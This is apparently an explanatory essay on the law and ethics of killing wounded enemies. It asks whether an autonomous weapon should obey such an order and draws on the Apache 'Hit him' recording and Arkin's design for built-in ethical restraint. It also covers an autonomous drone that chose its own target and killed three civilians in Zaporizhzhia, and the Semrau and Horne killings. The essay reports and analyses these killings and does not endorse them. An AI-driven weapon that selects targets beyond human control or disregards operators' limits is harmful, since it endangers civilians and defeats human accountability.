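# Should an autonomous weapon obey an order to kill a wounded enemy who is out of the fight?

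## What is the case, and what does the law say about killing a disabled enemy?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. It permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters, but not those who are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". A fighter is hors de combat if he has been captured, is clearly surrendering, or is defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. A soldier who is ordered to kill such a person must refuse. Armed forces have now begun to use autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Some engineers have proposed giving these weapons a built-in rule against firing on a disabled enemy, even when ordered to. Discussion of whether a weapon should work that way often goes back to one short piece of film.

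### The Apache case

The case comes from a video known as "Apache Rules the Night". *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a 2009 technical report from the Georgia Institute of Technology by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, used it as a test scenario. In their summary, an Apache attack helicopter fires on three insurgents who are laying an improvised explosive device, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then instructed to kill the wounded man.

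The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who led that work, later published part of the audio. His conference slides, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014), give the exchange from just after the first truck was destroyed. The pilot asks whether to take out the other truck. A second speaker agrees, but tells him to wait for movement beside it. The pilot sees movement and reports, "He's wounded." The reply, which Arkin marks as coming without hesitation, is "Hit him." The pilot says he is targeting the truck, and the second speaker corrects him, telling him to aim forward of the truck to hit both it and the man. The pilot shifts his aim, the weapon fires and the man dies.

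That correction matters legally. A truck that insurgents are using to lay bombs is a lawful target, and if a strike on it had also killed a man lying nearby, the argument would be about incidental harm. But the second speaker made the man himself the target after hearing that he was wounded.

Much is still uncertain. Arkin identifies the speakers only as "believed to be" the pilot and a commander, who may have been somewhere else. Nobody on the recording mentions a gun, but the transcript is partial, so an earlier remark about a weapon could be missing. Most importantly, the pilot describes the man's condition only as "wounded." Movement caught the pilot's attention, but the man might have been crawling for cover, reaching for something in the truck or writhing in pain.

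Nobody in the transcript mentions surrender or capture either. Arkin and colleagues listed injury after surrender and the killing of prisoners among the possible violations, but both look doubtful on the transcript alone. If the killing was a crime, it was more likely because the man's wounds had left him unable to defend himself, and the recording doesn't establish whether they had. The report concluded that the event "likely violated ethical battlefield conduct", and "likely" seems about right.

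The 2009 experiment tested a "responsibility advisor", a program that shows an operator his legal duties before a mission. One of the experimenters played a naive user, logged in and prepared a similar mission for an uncrewed aircraft, and the program displayed the duties concerning prisoners and the law of war. The experiment checked that the right text appeared on a screen and did not require any machine to observe the man and work out his condition.

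### Autonomous weapons and the orders that can reach them

The Apache had a crew, and even with a remotely operated drone, whose pilot is on the ground, a person picks each target and fires. An autonomous weapon does both without a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, and the US military's Directive 3000.09 define such weapons in almost identical words, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The ICRC adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, explained in a 2019 policy note that sensors gather data, algorithms compare it with stored target profiles, and the weapon applies force before any human has evaluated what the sensors picked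 up.

A weapon can use AI without being autonomous in this sense. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that a system may navigate by AI, or recommend an engagement, and still leave the decision to fire to an operator. Arkin and colleagues base the distinction on who holds the authority to kill. Their "autonomous robot" makes its own decisions within a mission, whereas a robot under a person's direct authority is "an extension of a human soldier".

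People can give an autonomous weapon orders at several stages. The first is programming, when they write the target profiles and the limits on force into code. Those limits include the rules of engagement, a state's own instructions on when its forces may use force. An instruction to treat every human shape as a target could be added at this stage, as could a rule against firing on the wounded. Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility at this stage to the officer who drafts the rules and to whoever translates them for the machine. The next stage is mission tasking, when a commander sets the area and the classes of target. In Arkin and colleagues' design, the operator must read and accept each obligation to fire individually before launch.

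An order can also arrive during the attack, as "Hit him" did. A weapon that fires at a man whom a commander has just pointed out does not fully fit the definition, because it is not selecting its own target, at least for that shot. Arkin and colleagues accept this, and say that a command that overrides the weapon's rules turns it from an autonomous robot into an extension of the warfighter, and that those who gave the command must accept all responsibility. Applied to a machine, the Apache problem therefore concerns a weapon that could select its own target but is ordered to fire at one that a human chose and its rules forbid it to attack.

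An autonomous weapon needs a working radio link to receive orders after launch, and some of those now flying have none. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, 14 km behind the front. Investigators who examined the wreckage found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. According to a New York Times investigation that Hindustan Times summarised, one drone's software selected its target, most likely propane tanks of a kind its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed and hit an apartment building, and three civilians died. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. No commander could have ordered that drone to kill or spare a wounded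 man after launch, because its actions depended entirely on its programming and tasking.

Most of the drones the two armies fly are less autonomous than this. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. Usually an operator designates the target and the software keeps tracking it after jamming cuts the link. Both sides now do this routinely, and Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, with a human still deciding whether to use the technology. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) similarly warned against reading "unmanned" as "autonomous". It also claimed that fully autonomous systems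 do not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, which is hard to maintain after the Zaporizhzhia findings.

The one report of something closer to the present question is New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). It relied on a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who described a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. This is thin evidence from an industry insider. Activists at a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026 said autonomous weapons had been used in select instances but not widely rolled out (WFTV 2026, carrying an Associated Press report). The states at that conference agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. For now, autonomous weapons come under the same general law as rifles and helicopters.

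### The prohibitions

The law against killing a disabled enemy dates back at least to the Lieber Code, which the Union Army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War. The Code prescribed death for anyone who killed an enemy "already wholly disabled" or ordered soldiers to do so. The modern rule appears in several overlapping texts, which is useful because some states haven't joined all the treaties and some fighters don't fit every definition.

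The fullest statement of the rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions in wars between states. Article 41 forbids making a person the object of attack if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that the person is hors de combat. The words "should recognise" make the standard partly objective, so a pilot who did not look cannot plead ignorance. Under Article 85, such an attack is a grave breach, the most serious class of violation, if the attacker knows the person is hors de combat, the attack is wilful, and it causes death or serious injury.

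The United States has signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Like every state, however, it is bound by the First Geneva Convention of 1949. Article 12 requires the parties to respect and protect wounded and sick members of the armed forces "in all circumstances" and strictly prohibits any attempt on their lives. Article 50 lists wilful killing as a grave breach. States must search for anyone who commits or orders a grave breach and either try them or hand them over for trial.

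An insurgent burying a bomb at night may not count under that convention as a member of the armed forces, or of the militias it treats in the same way. Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions, covers many of the fighters whom that convention leaves out. It applies to conflicts that are not between states, and it prohibits the murder of anyone taking no active part in hostilities, including fighters whom "sickness, wounds, detention, or any other cause" has placed hors de combat. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, binds them whatever treaties they have ratified. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the ban on attacking people hors de combat as Rule 47 and finds that it holds in every kind of armed conflict. The status of the man beside the truck therefore affects only which text protects him.

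The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes individuals criminally liable for such killings. In wars between states, its list of crimes includes wilful killing, and also killing or wounding a combatant who has laid down his arms or has no means of defence left, and "has surrendered at discretion". Read literally, the second offence would not cover an unconscious man, because he cannot surrender. But the court's Elements of Crimes, which set out what a prosecutor must prove, require only that the victim was hors de combat and that the killer knew the facts that made him so. In internal conflicts, the equivalent crime is murder.

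Denial of quarter is a separate offence that covers ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Article 40 of the Protocol and customary Rule 46 prohibit all three, and the Rome Statute makes it a crime to declare that no quarter will be given. "Hit him" was an order about one man and does not by itself amount to a denial of quarter. An order to "leave nobody alive" would be a denial of quarter, and it would be unlawful as soon as it was given.

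With an autonomous weapon, a commander could easily give the second sort of order without saying it aloud, by tasking the weapon to attack everyone in a zone until nothing moves. The instruction to the drones in the Ukrainian test sounds uncomfortably similar, if the account is accurate. Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which cannot detect surrender, so a weapon's inability to detect it is not enough to show that the rule was broken. The rule forbids a decision to leave no survivors, and proof of that decision has to come from what the people involved knew and intended when they set the weapon its task. Article 36 argues more tentatively that targeting people by profile may mean the ban on denying quarter is applied unequally among combatants.

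### Who is out of the fight

Article 41 protects people in three situations. The first is when they are in the enemy's power, as a prisoner under guard clearly is. Lawyers disagree about who else the phrase covers, and in particular whether it covers a man on open ground beneath an armed helicopter who cannot hit back. Armed forces have generally resisted reading it that broadly, because it would then protect a great many people who have neither been hurt nor surrendered. The Protocol also requires captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners in the usual way to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. A helicopter crew or a drone cannot take a wounded man prisoner, but that does not permit either to kill him.

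A person may also clearly express an intention to surrender, for instance by putting down his weapon and raising his hands. Running away does not express that intention, and an army may fire on retreating soldiers. An attacker need not pause to invite surrender but may not reject it once it is offered. Soldiers can surrender without facing a human opponent. Ukraine's president said that the Russian soldiers in The Decoder's report surrendered to ground robots in an operation without any Ukrainian infantry.

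The remaining way to be out of the fight, and the one that matters for the Apache case, is incapacity. The person must be unable to defend himself because he is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness. Rule 47 adds shipwreck as a cause. An incapacitated person does not have to signal surrender or want to, and he may still hate his enemy.

Whichever route applies, the person keeps the protection only while he abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape. A prisoner who grabs a guard's pistol loses the protection, and so does a man who raises a white flag and then throws a grenade. The escape condition makes good sense for a captive, but much less for a casualty whom nobody has captured, because he has nothing to escape from.

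Article 36 says that an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is protected against direct attack, and must do everything feasible to verify the target. The Protocol's express presumption is narrower and covers only doubt about whether someone is a civilian. An attacker who knows that the target is an enemy fighter, but is unsure how badly he is hurt, has to rely on what he "should" recognise in the circumstances. Whether a machine's sensors could meet that standard is a hard technical question.

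### Four wounded men

Suppose that four enemy fighters lie in the same field after an exchange of fire.

An unconscious enemy is the easy case. He cannot defend himself, commit a hostile act or escape, so nobody may attack him. A loaded rifle under his hand makes no difference while he stays unconscious. He is protected even if he is likely to recover and fight again next year, because the rule depends on his current condition.

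Another man has a shattered leg but is still firing, so he is a lawful target. A wound alone does not protect a soldier, because many wounded soldiers keep fighting. If the law forbade shooting back at them, soldiers could not defend themselves, and few armies would keep such a rule for long. The law therefore protects those who have lost the ability to fight, and a wound is evidence of that loss, though sometimes poor evidence. Pretending to be incapacitated in order to kill an enemy who holds his fire is a violation called perfidy. If the man with the shattered leg passes out, he becomes protected. The attacker is not a criminal because of bullets already in the air, but may well be one if he fires again after seeing the man go limp. In the Apache case there was time for a report, an order, a misunderstanding and a correction before the weapon fired.

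The man who is crawling towards a rifle is a lawful target too. If he can reach the rifle and use it, his wounds have not made him incapable of defending himself, and he was never hors de combat. Even if his wounds had put him hors de combat, going for a weapon is a hostile act and ends his protection. The attacker does not have to wait until the man's finger is on the trigger, but he does need a reasonable basis for thinking that the man is going for the rifle, since a casualty dragging himself towards a ditch may happen to have a rifle in his path.

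The man crawling away is the hardest of the four cases. The argument for attacking him is that the law allows attacks on retreating soldiers, and that Article 41 protects even an incapacitated man only if he does not try to escape. The argument against seems stronger. The article's test for incapacity is whether he can defend himself, and a man may be able to drag himself ten metres but still be unable to do that. He is in nobody's custody, so "escape" is a poor description of what he is doing. Article 8 of the Protocol also separately defines "the wounded" as people who need medical care and refrain from hostile acts. That definition has no condition about escape, and a man crawling towards help meets it. The better view is that nobody may fire on him if he is badly hurt and unarmed. A lightly wounded man returning to his unit with his weapon is still a retreating soldier, so he may be attacked.

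The man in the Apache video falls somewhere between the last two. Exactly where depends on what was in the truck and what he was doing beside it. The order to hit him was given without anyone asking about either.

### Why there is no exception for mercy

The law prohibits killing a dying enemy to end his pain, although soldiers sometimes do this and an order to do it can sound humane. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention prohibits "any attempts" upon the lives of the wounded and does not mention motive. A mercy killing is still a "wilful killing" because "wilful" means that the killer intended to kill, whatever his reason.

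There are practical reasons not to make an exception for mercy killing. A soldier is seldom competent to judge that a wound is beyond treatment, especially from a helicopter, and the casualty has usually not asked to die. The convention already addresses his suffering through a duty to search for the wounded, collect them and care for them. An exception would also be very easy to abuse, because anyone who shot a wounded prisoner could claim that the man had been past saving, and the killing would have destroyed the best evidence against that claim.

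National courts have sometimes upheld the rule but punished offenders lightly. In 2005 an American court martial convicted Captain Rogelio Maynulet of assault with intent to commit voluntary manslaughter for shooting a gravely wounded Iraqi. Maynulet said he did it to end the man's suffering. The court dismissed him from the Army but did not send him to prison.

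## Why may a disabled enemy not be killed?

Maynulet's light sentence suggests that the court accepted the rule but doubted how much blame he deserved for breaking it. Whether the rule should ever have exceptions depends on why it exists. There are four main arguments for it. The first is that killing a disabled enemy is unnecessary, and the second is that he has lost whatever made him a fair target. The third is that each side spares the other's wounded in exchange for the same treatment, and the fourth is that anyone owes a helpless person humanity. These arguments lead to the same conclusion about most wounded men, but not about a man who will recover, a man whose own army kills prisoners, or a man who is dying in agony.

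### Two early texts

Article 71 of the Lieber Code forbids killing a disabled enemy but gives no reason for the rule. Other articles do give reasons. Article 68 treats killing as a means to an end that lies beyond the war, and adds that "unnecessary or revengeful destruction of life is not lawful". Article 16 rules out wounding "except in fight", along with any hostile act that makes the return to peace needlessly difficult. These two articles appeal to necessity. Article 4 appeals to humanity, which it says befits a soldier more than other men because he has "the power of his arms against the unarmed".

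The Code also made quarter conditional. Troops known to give no quarter were to receive none, and a man who had already received quarter could still be executed if, within three days of the battle, his captors found that he belonged to such a corps. A commander "in great straits" could refuse quarter if he could not take prisoners and survive. But under Article 61, even troops who give no quarter have "no right to kill enemies already disabled on the ground". On the natural reading, a disabled man in 1863 had firmer protection than a man who was surrendering, because it did not depend on the attacker's predicament.

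Five years later an international military commission met in St Petersburg at Russia's invitation and produced the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. According to its preamble, the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve this. Weapons that uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that object, and using them is therefore contrary to the laws of humanity.

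The binding part of the St Petersburg Declaration is far narrower than its preamble. The parties renounced only explosive or incendiary projectiles under 400 grammes, only in wars among themselves, and only until a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. The text does not mention shooting a man who is already disabled. A prohibition on doing so has to come from the preamble's reasoning that disabling him is enough, which would make a second shot excessive.

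### Necessity

The necessity argument generalizes the same reasoning. Killing a person is wrong unless something justifies it. In war, the justification is that killing removes a threat. A disabled enemy is no longer a threat, so nothing justifies killing him.

Soldiers may lawfully kill many people who threaten nobody at that moment. On the usual view, an army may bomb a barracks at night or fire on a retreating column. If an unconscious soldier is protected because he poses no present threat, a sleeping one should be too, and the two may look alike from the air.

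The best reply is that "threat" has to mean the ability to fight, not what someone is doing at the time. A sleeping soldier may be firing within a minute of waking, and a retreating column can turn round or defend the next town, but an unconscious casualty can't fight even if his own side orders him to.

This reply doesn't settle the question, because a man who can't fight now may be able to fight later. A concussed man may be back with his unit next week, and a man with a broken leg next spring. Armies work hard to return their wounded to duty, so their enemies have an interest in preventing it. The usual answer is that capture prevents it just as well as killing. Infantry who reach the casualty first can capture him, but the Apache crew could not. If friends of the man beside the truck had collected him that night, he might have been burying bombs again by the summer.

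A defender of the necessity argument can say that a disabled enemy's possible return to fighting is too remote to justify killing him. Otherwise, the same reasoning would permit killing prisoners, who sometimes escape, and perhaps boys a year short of military age. That seems right, but necessity alone does not determine how remote the possibility must be. A commander who was confident that a particular man would recover and could not be captured would have some military reason to kill him. The necessity argument therefore creates a strong presumption against killing disabled enemies, but that presumption weakens where capture is impossible.

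### Goodman and Schmitt on capture

Applied consistently, the necessity argument also protects people who are not disabled. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, defended a version of this conclusion in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). He argued that soldiers should not injure an enemy they could capture instead, or kill one they could put out of action by injury. Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, had proposed much the same rule decades earlier, and the ICRC quoted him in its 2009 guidance.

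Goodman gives examples of conduct that might break the maxim. In one, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him in the back of the head, though the soldiers could easily seize him. In another, a platoon with time to spare discovers a fighter hiding at the bottom of a well. He has a handgun but no food or rope, and the officer in charge has three grenades dropped on him. Neither victim is wounded or has offered to surrender. Goodman's rule covers only manifestly unnecessary killing. In his core cases, this means that capture would work as well and would not endanger the attackers.

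Goodman bases his legal case on two articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 35 bans weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury, a rule he traces back to the St Petersburg Declaration. Article 41 protects anyone "in the power of" an enemy. The 1949 convention on prisoners of war covered people who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy, and Goodman argues that the drafters of the 1977 Protocol dropped "fallen" to protect people not yet seized. He cites the ICRC's commentary, which applies the phrase to cases where land forces have an adversary at their mercy through overwhelming firepower.

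Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, replied in *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013) that existing law imposes no duty to wound or capture an enemy instead of killing him. He added that soldiers seldom get the chance to choose between wounding and killing. Corn, Blank and colleagues agreed in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (2013), arguing that soldiers may use lethal force against an identified enemy fighter as a first resort, but that this authority ends when he is hors de combat. *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture*, on the law blog Opinio Juris (2013), pointed out that one scholar Goodman relied on was discussing weapons that make death inevitable after the battle, not a soldier's choice to kill when he could capture. The St Petersburg preamble can be read the same way.

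Goodman concedes that, apart from the ban on superfluous injury, almost no treaty provision expressly limits force in this way, and that state practice is a weak point. Armies often hold back when they could kill, but his critics attribute this to policy. He replies that nobody has produced much evidence of state practice supporting the opposing view either. According to the ICRC's record of its consultations, no expert claimed that a commander should in practice kill unarmed enemies whom he could clearly capture without undue risk.

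Schmitt's theory differs from Goodman's, but he would extend hors de combat status to fighters whom an attacker has "effectively captured", and he accepts that this would often lead to Goodman's result. The extension would probably protect the commander in the shower. The man in the well is a harder case because he still has his handgun.

Goodman's position seems stronger as a moral view than as an account of current law. If necessity were the law's only basis, the naked commander would be as clearly protected as an unconscious private. The law instead gives soldiers a general permission to kill enemy fighters and withdraws it for certain classes of people. It works this way partly because soldiers under fire cannot assess each enemy separately. But it also leaves room for the idea that a disabled man is protected because of something about him, and not just because killing him is useless.

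### Liability

According to the liability argument, everyone has a right not to be killed, but a person can lose it through his own conduct. Philosophers then call him "liable" to be killed, meaning that killing him does not wrong him. An enemy fighter is liable while he fights but not once he is disabled, and killing him then violates his right as any other murder would. The argument depends on what makes him liable in the first place, and the two most influential writers on the subject disagree about that.

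In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer held that soldiers on either side lose their immunity from attack when they become dangerous to other people, and regain it when they stop being dangerous. An invader and the conscript resisting him may therefore each kill the other without doing wrong, although the government that ordered the invasion has done a very great wrong. This view accounts for a feature of the law that goes back to the Lieber Code, whose Article 67 barred a government from treating prisoners differently because it thought their cause unjust.

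Walzer's account has its own difficulty with the sleeping soldier. He discussed soldiers who could not bring themselves to shoot an enemy in their sights because he was bathing or running along half-dressed. Walzer sympathised with them but thought they were entitled to shoot. So a soldier is "dangerous" in Walzer's sense because he belongs to a fighting force, even when he personally is harmless. A wounded man still belongs to that force, at least on paper. To protect him, Walzer has to say that the wound has ended his part in the fighting, which brings back the question about the man who will recover.

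Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that no one loses the right to life merely by being dangerous. A police officer who shoots at a murderer in the middle of a killing spree is dangerous to him, but the murderer does not gain a right to shoot back. McMahan held that people become liable to be killed when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjustified harm. Someone who fights for an unjust cause is therefore generally liable, but someone who fights for a just cause by legitimate means is not, and an enemy who kills him wrongs him whether or not he is wounded.

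This creates an obvious problem for the rule against killing disabled enemies. A man who spent the morning shooting at people who were only defending their homes is still just as responsible for it when he is lying unconscious in a ditch, so McMahan's view might seem to let the defenders kill him.

McMahan has a good reply in most cases. Liability is different from desert, and killing someone because he deserves it would be punishment. On McMahan's account, a person is liable to be killed only if killing him is necessary to help avert a wrongful threat for which he is responsible. If the threat has passed, his guilt does not permit anyone to kill him. But this reply fails in the same kind of case as the necessity argument. Suppose the man in the ditch will certainly recover and return to the unjust war, and the defenders cannot capture him. He is responsible for the threat he will pose, and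 killing him now would remove it. It is hard to see how McMahan's theory could rule that out in principle.

McMahan would still not write the permission into law, because he separates the morality of war from the laws that armies ought to have. Nearly every army believes that its cause is just, so a law that allowed the just side to kill wounded enemies would in practice allow both sides to. McMahan can therefore support an absolute legal rule for practical reasons, but his account of liability supports only a presumption against killing the wounded. Walzer's account protects them more firmly, because a soldier can apply it without first deciding who started the war.

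### Exchange

The exchange argument is that armies should spare enemies who stop fighting because both sides gain. An enemy who surrenders gives up his chance to kill his attackers, and they spare his life in return. The practice also encourages other soldiers to surrender sooner, since they have little reason to stop fighting if they expect to be killed anyway. Of the four arguments, this one depends least on goodwill, which may be why commanders who felt nothing for the enemy have often kept the rule.

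An unconscious man, however, has made no bargain. He did not choose to stop fighting, and he may have been trying to kill his attacker when he passed out, so sparing him does not reward a decision he made.

One answer is that the bargain is between the two armies. Each will have wounded men within the other's reach, and no soldier knows before a battle whether he will be one of them, so nearly all would accept a rule protecting the wounded on both sides. The rule can also give a wounded man's comrades less reason to fight on. If they believe the enemy will shoot him, they may keep fighting over him when they would otherwise have withdrawn or surrendered.

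Even so, people usually think that one side's breach of a bargain releases the other. The Lieber Code accepted this for quarter, and the St Petersburg Declaration lapsed when a state outside the agreement joined the war. If an enemy routinely kills the wounded, the exchange argument gives little reason to spare his, beyond the hope of restoring the practice. A killing that nobody will discover also won't discourage anyone from surrendering. The modern rule forbids killing the wounded in both cases, so exchange cannot be its only basis. Exchange supports a strong presumption against such killings, but one that depends on how the enemy behaves and whether the killing will become known.

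### Humanity

According to the humanity argument, a person matters whatever side he is on and whatever he has done. Someone who is helpless and at another person's mercy therefore has a claim on that person, who must at least not kill him and should care for him if possible. Since a disabled enemy is helpless in this way, nobody may kill him. The argument also explains the duty to treat the wounded, which necessity and liability do not. Under those two arguments, soldiers could walk past a casualty and let him bleed to death, but the Lieber Code already required medical treatment for every captured wounded enemy.

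The argument for sparing a disabled enemy does not depend on his innocence, so it covers even someone who was planting a bomb a minute ago, though many people resist applying it to him. A soldier who shoots him on the ground punishes him without a trial. If he has committed crimes, a court can try him, and Article 59 of the Code kept a prisoner answerable for crimes committed before his capture.

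It is harder to explain why helplessness should protect a wounded soldier but not a sleeping one, or an infantryman in a trench who can do nothing about the shells falling on him. The humanity argument has to rely on necessity here. The infantryman's army can still use him, so attacking him is part of fighting it, but the wounded soldier is out of the fight. Necessity helps to identify who is out of the fight, and humanity explains why a military reason for killing that person, such as his likely recovery, should not count.

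The humanity argument supports a rule without exceptions if it is about the limits on what anyone may do to a helpless person. If it is about concern for the wounded enemy's welfare, it can support an exception when he is in agony and certain to die, because killing him may look like the last kind thing anyone can do for him.

### Captain Semrau

Captain Robert Semrau, a Canadian infantry officer, led a four-man team that mentored an Afghan army company in Helmand province. According to the judge's reasons for sentence in *R. v. Semrau* (2010), the company ran into an enemy position on 19 October 2008, and attack helicopters went in to suppress it. Semrau and the Afghan company commander then came across an unarmed, wounded insurgent lying on a path beside a cornfield. They looked at him briefly and went on to a second insurgent, who was dead. Semrau came back so that his partner could photograph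 the first man for intelligence purposes. After his partner took the pictures, Semrau shot the man.

According to *Behind Robert Semrau's dismissal* in Maclean's, an American Apache helicopter had caused the man's original wounds, and one witness described him as "98 per cent" dead. Semrau told his comrades that he couldn't have lived with himself if he had left the man to suffer.

Prosecutors charged Semrau with second-degree murder, attempted murder, disgraceful conduct and negligent performance of a military duty. In July 2010 a panel of four members of the Canadian Forces convicted him of disgraceful conduct and acquitted him of the other charges (Government of Canada, 2010). The panel gave no reasons. Maclean's attributed the murder acquittal to doubt about whether Semrau's bullets had caused the death, since nobody ever recovered the body. That doubt can't fully explain the verdict,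 because the panel also acquitted him of attempted murder, which does not require a death. The military historian Jack Granatstein, quoted in the Maclean's article *Acquitted of murder in an alleged mercy killing*, thought that the panel had "half-accepted mercy killing", which is a guess but fits the verdict better.

The prosecution asked for dismissal with disgrace and two years less a day in prison. The defence proposed a reduction in rank and a severe reprimand. The judge, Lieutenant-Colonel Jean-Guy Perron, dismissed Semrau from the forces and reduced him to second lieutenant, but did not imprison him.

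There is a serious moral case for what Semrau did. He had no military purpose and nothing to gain, and the judge accepted that he might have honestly believed he was doing the right thing. If the wounded man had only minutes of pain left, it is not obvious that dying sooner was worse for him. The necessity and liability arguments give little ground for condemning the shot, because they show that the war gave Semrau no reason to kill the man, and he was not relying on a reason of that kind.

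Most of Perron's criticism of Semrau concerned discipline. "Decisions based on personal values cannot prevail over lawful commands," he told Semrau. By firing, Semrau had forced his own men to choose between reporting their leader and keeping quiet about an unlawful act, and he had set a bad example for the Afghan soldiers he was there to mentor. These harms are real, but they do not settle whether he wronged the man on the path.

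Consent seems more important. Defenders of assisted dying usually rely on a patient's considered request, and the judge's account mentions no request from this man. Semrau decided within minutes, during a military operation, that a stranger's life was no longer worth continuing. The stranger was also an enemy, which is a reason to trust Semrau's judgment less even if his motive was kind. Any insurgent watching would have seen a Canadian officer shoot a wounded prisoner, with no way of knowing that he meant it as mercy.

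Perron also considered an American case from Iraq in 2004. Staff Sergeant Horne had tried to rescue a man from a burning truck full of explosives. The man fell to the ground terribly injured, and Horne discussed with his officer and another sergeant whether to kill him to end his suffering. The officer told Horne to do it. The other sergeant shot the man several times, and when Horne saw that the man was still alive, he shot him once in the head. Horne pleaded guilty to murder, and an appeal reduced his confinement from three years to one. A kind motive may justify a lighter punishment, but it does not give soldiers permission to kill.

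### Could anything justify an exception?

Suppose a patrol of six soldiers is hiding behind enemy lines when it comes across an enemy soldier with two shattered legs. He cannot fight, and the patrol cannot carry him. If his own side finds him alive, he will tell them which way the patrol went, and they will probably hunt it down.

Necessity gives the patrol leader a reason to kill him, since six lives may depend on it. McMahan's theory might also support killing him if his cause is unjust and he would be responsible for what followed. On Walzer's view the answer is unclear, because the only danger he poses is what he may say. The exchange argument counts against killing him, but less strongly if nobody will ever find the body. Only the humanity argument, understood as a limit on what anyone may do to a helpless person, rules it out entirely. The other three support a strong presumption against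 killing him, which can give way when enough lives are at stake.

Even people who reject that strict view of humanity can support a law without exceptions. Someone like the patrol leader would have to apply any exception while frightened, short of time and trying to save his own life. The only person with a strong interest in objecting would be the man he is thinking of killing. Soldiers would therefore use an exception meant for true emergencies in many situations that only felt like emergencies. Walzer thought a political leader could override the rules of war when a whole community faced destruction, but one wounded man beside a truck will never pose that kind of danger.

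## When must a soldier refuse an order?

The law makes no exception for the patrol leader, but he might order one of his men to do the killing, as an officer told Staff Sergeant Horne to kill the burned man in Iraq. That soldier's duty to obey his superiors then conflicts with his duty not to kill a disabled enemy. The law resolves the conflict by limiting the duty to obey. Courts and governments have disagreed about where the limit lies and about what should happen to a soldier who obeys an order that falls outside it.

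### The duty to obey

Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, an article mainly about Italian military law, writes that armed forces are efficient partly because superiors have the power to give orders and subordinates have a duty to carry them out. A soldier who stops to debate an order to cross open ground may get the rest of his platoon killed. Armies therefore treat disobedience as a crime. Under Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006, a soldier who deliberately or recklessly disobeys a lawful command can go to prison for up to ten years.

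A soldier commits the offence of disobedience only if he refuses a lawful order. But he has to judge whether an order is lawful, often within seconds and with less information than his commander has. If he refuses a lawful order, he may face a court martial. If the law also punished him for obeying any order that later turned out to be unlawful, he would risk punishment for either mistake.

A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary understanding. He may generally trust his superiors about other orders. Grimal and Pollard defend this limit on the duty to refuse in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, arguing that most soldiers are not lawyers and should not have to carry out a full legal assessment of every instruction.

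### Refusal, excuse and punishment

People arguing about "superior orders" often treat three questions as one: whether a soldier must disobey, whether the order excuses him if he obeys, and whether it should at least reduce his sentence. The answers can differ for the same killing.

Under Rule 154 of the ICRC's study of customary law, "every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order". Under Rule 155, obeying an order does not relieve a soldier of criminal responsibility if he knew that the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so. Rule 155 therefore covers slightly more cases than Rule 154. A soldier with legal training, for example, might recognise a violation that his comrades would miss, and if he obeys anyway, he cannot plead that most people would have thought the order lawful.

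Under the stricter rule in the ICRC's teaching material for armed forces, a soldier who carries out an illegal order is guilty if he knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it illegal. The rule concerns knowledge of the facts, so it may excuse a gunner whose commander told him that a hospital was a barracks. Read literally, it does not excuse a gunner who knew it was a hospital but misunderstood the law. A soldier who sees that a man is helpless can hardly avoid knowing that shooting him is a crime.

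Countries differ on when a soldier can use following orders as a defence. Grimal and Pollard describe three versions. In some systems it is always a defence, in others only if the soldier believed the order was lawful, and in others only if that belief was also reasonable. American courts martial use the third version. An accused can rely on his orders unless he knew they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

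The Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which the Allies adopted in 1945 to try the leaders of Nazi Germany, completely removed obedience to orders as a defence. The tribunal could still treat a defendant's orders as a reason for a lighter sentence "if the Tribunal determines that justice so requires". Such a strict rule was easier to justify for ministers and field marshals than for a private.

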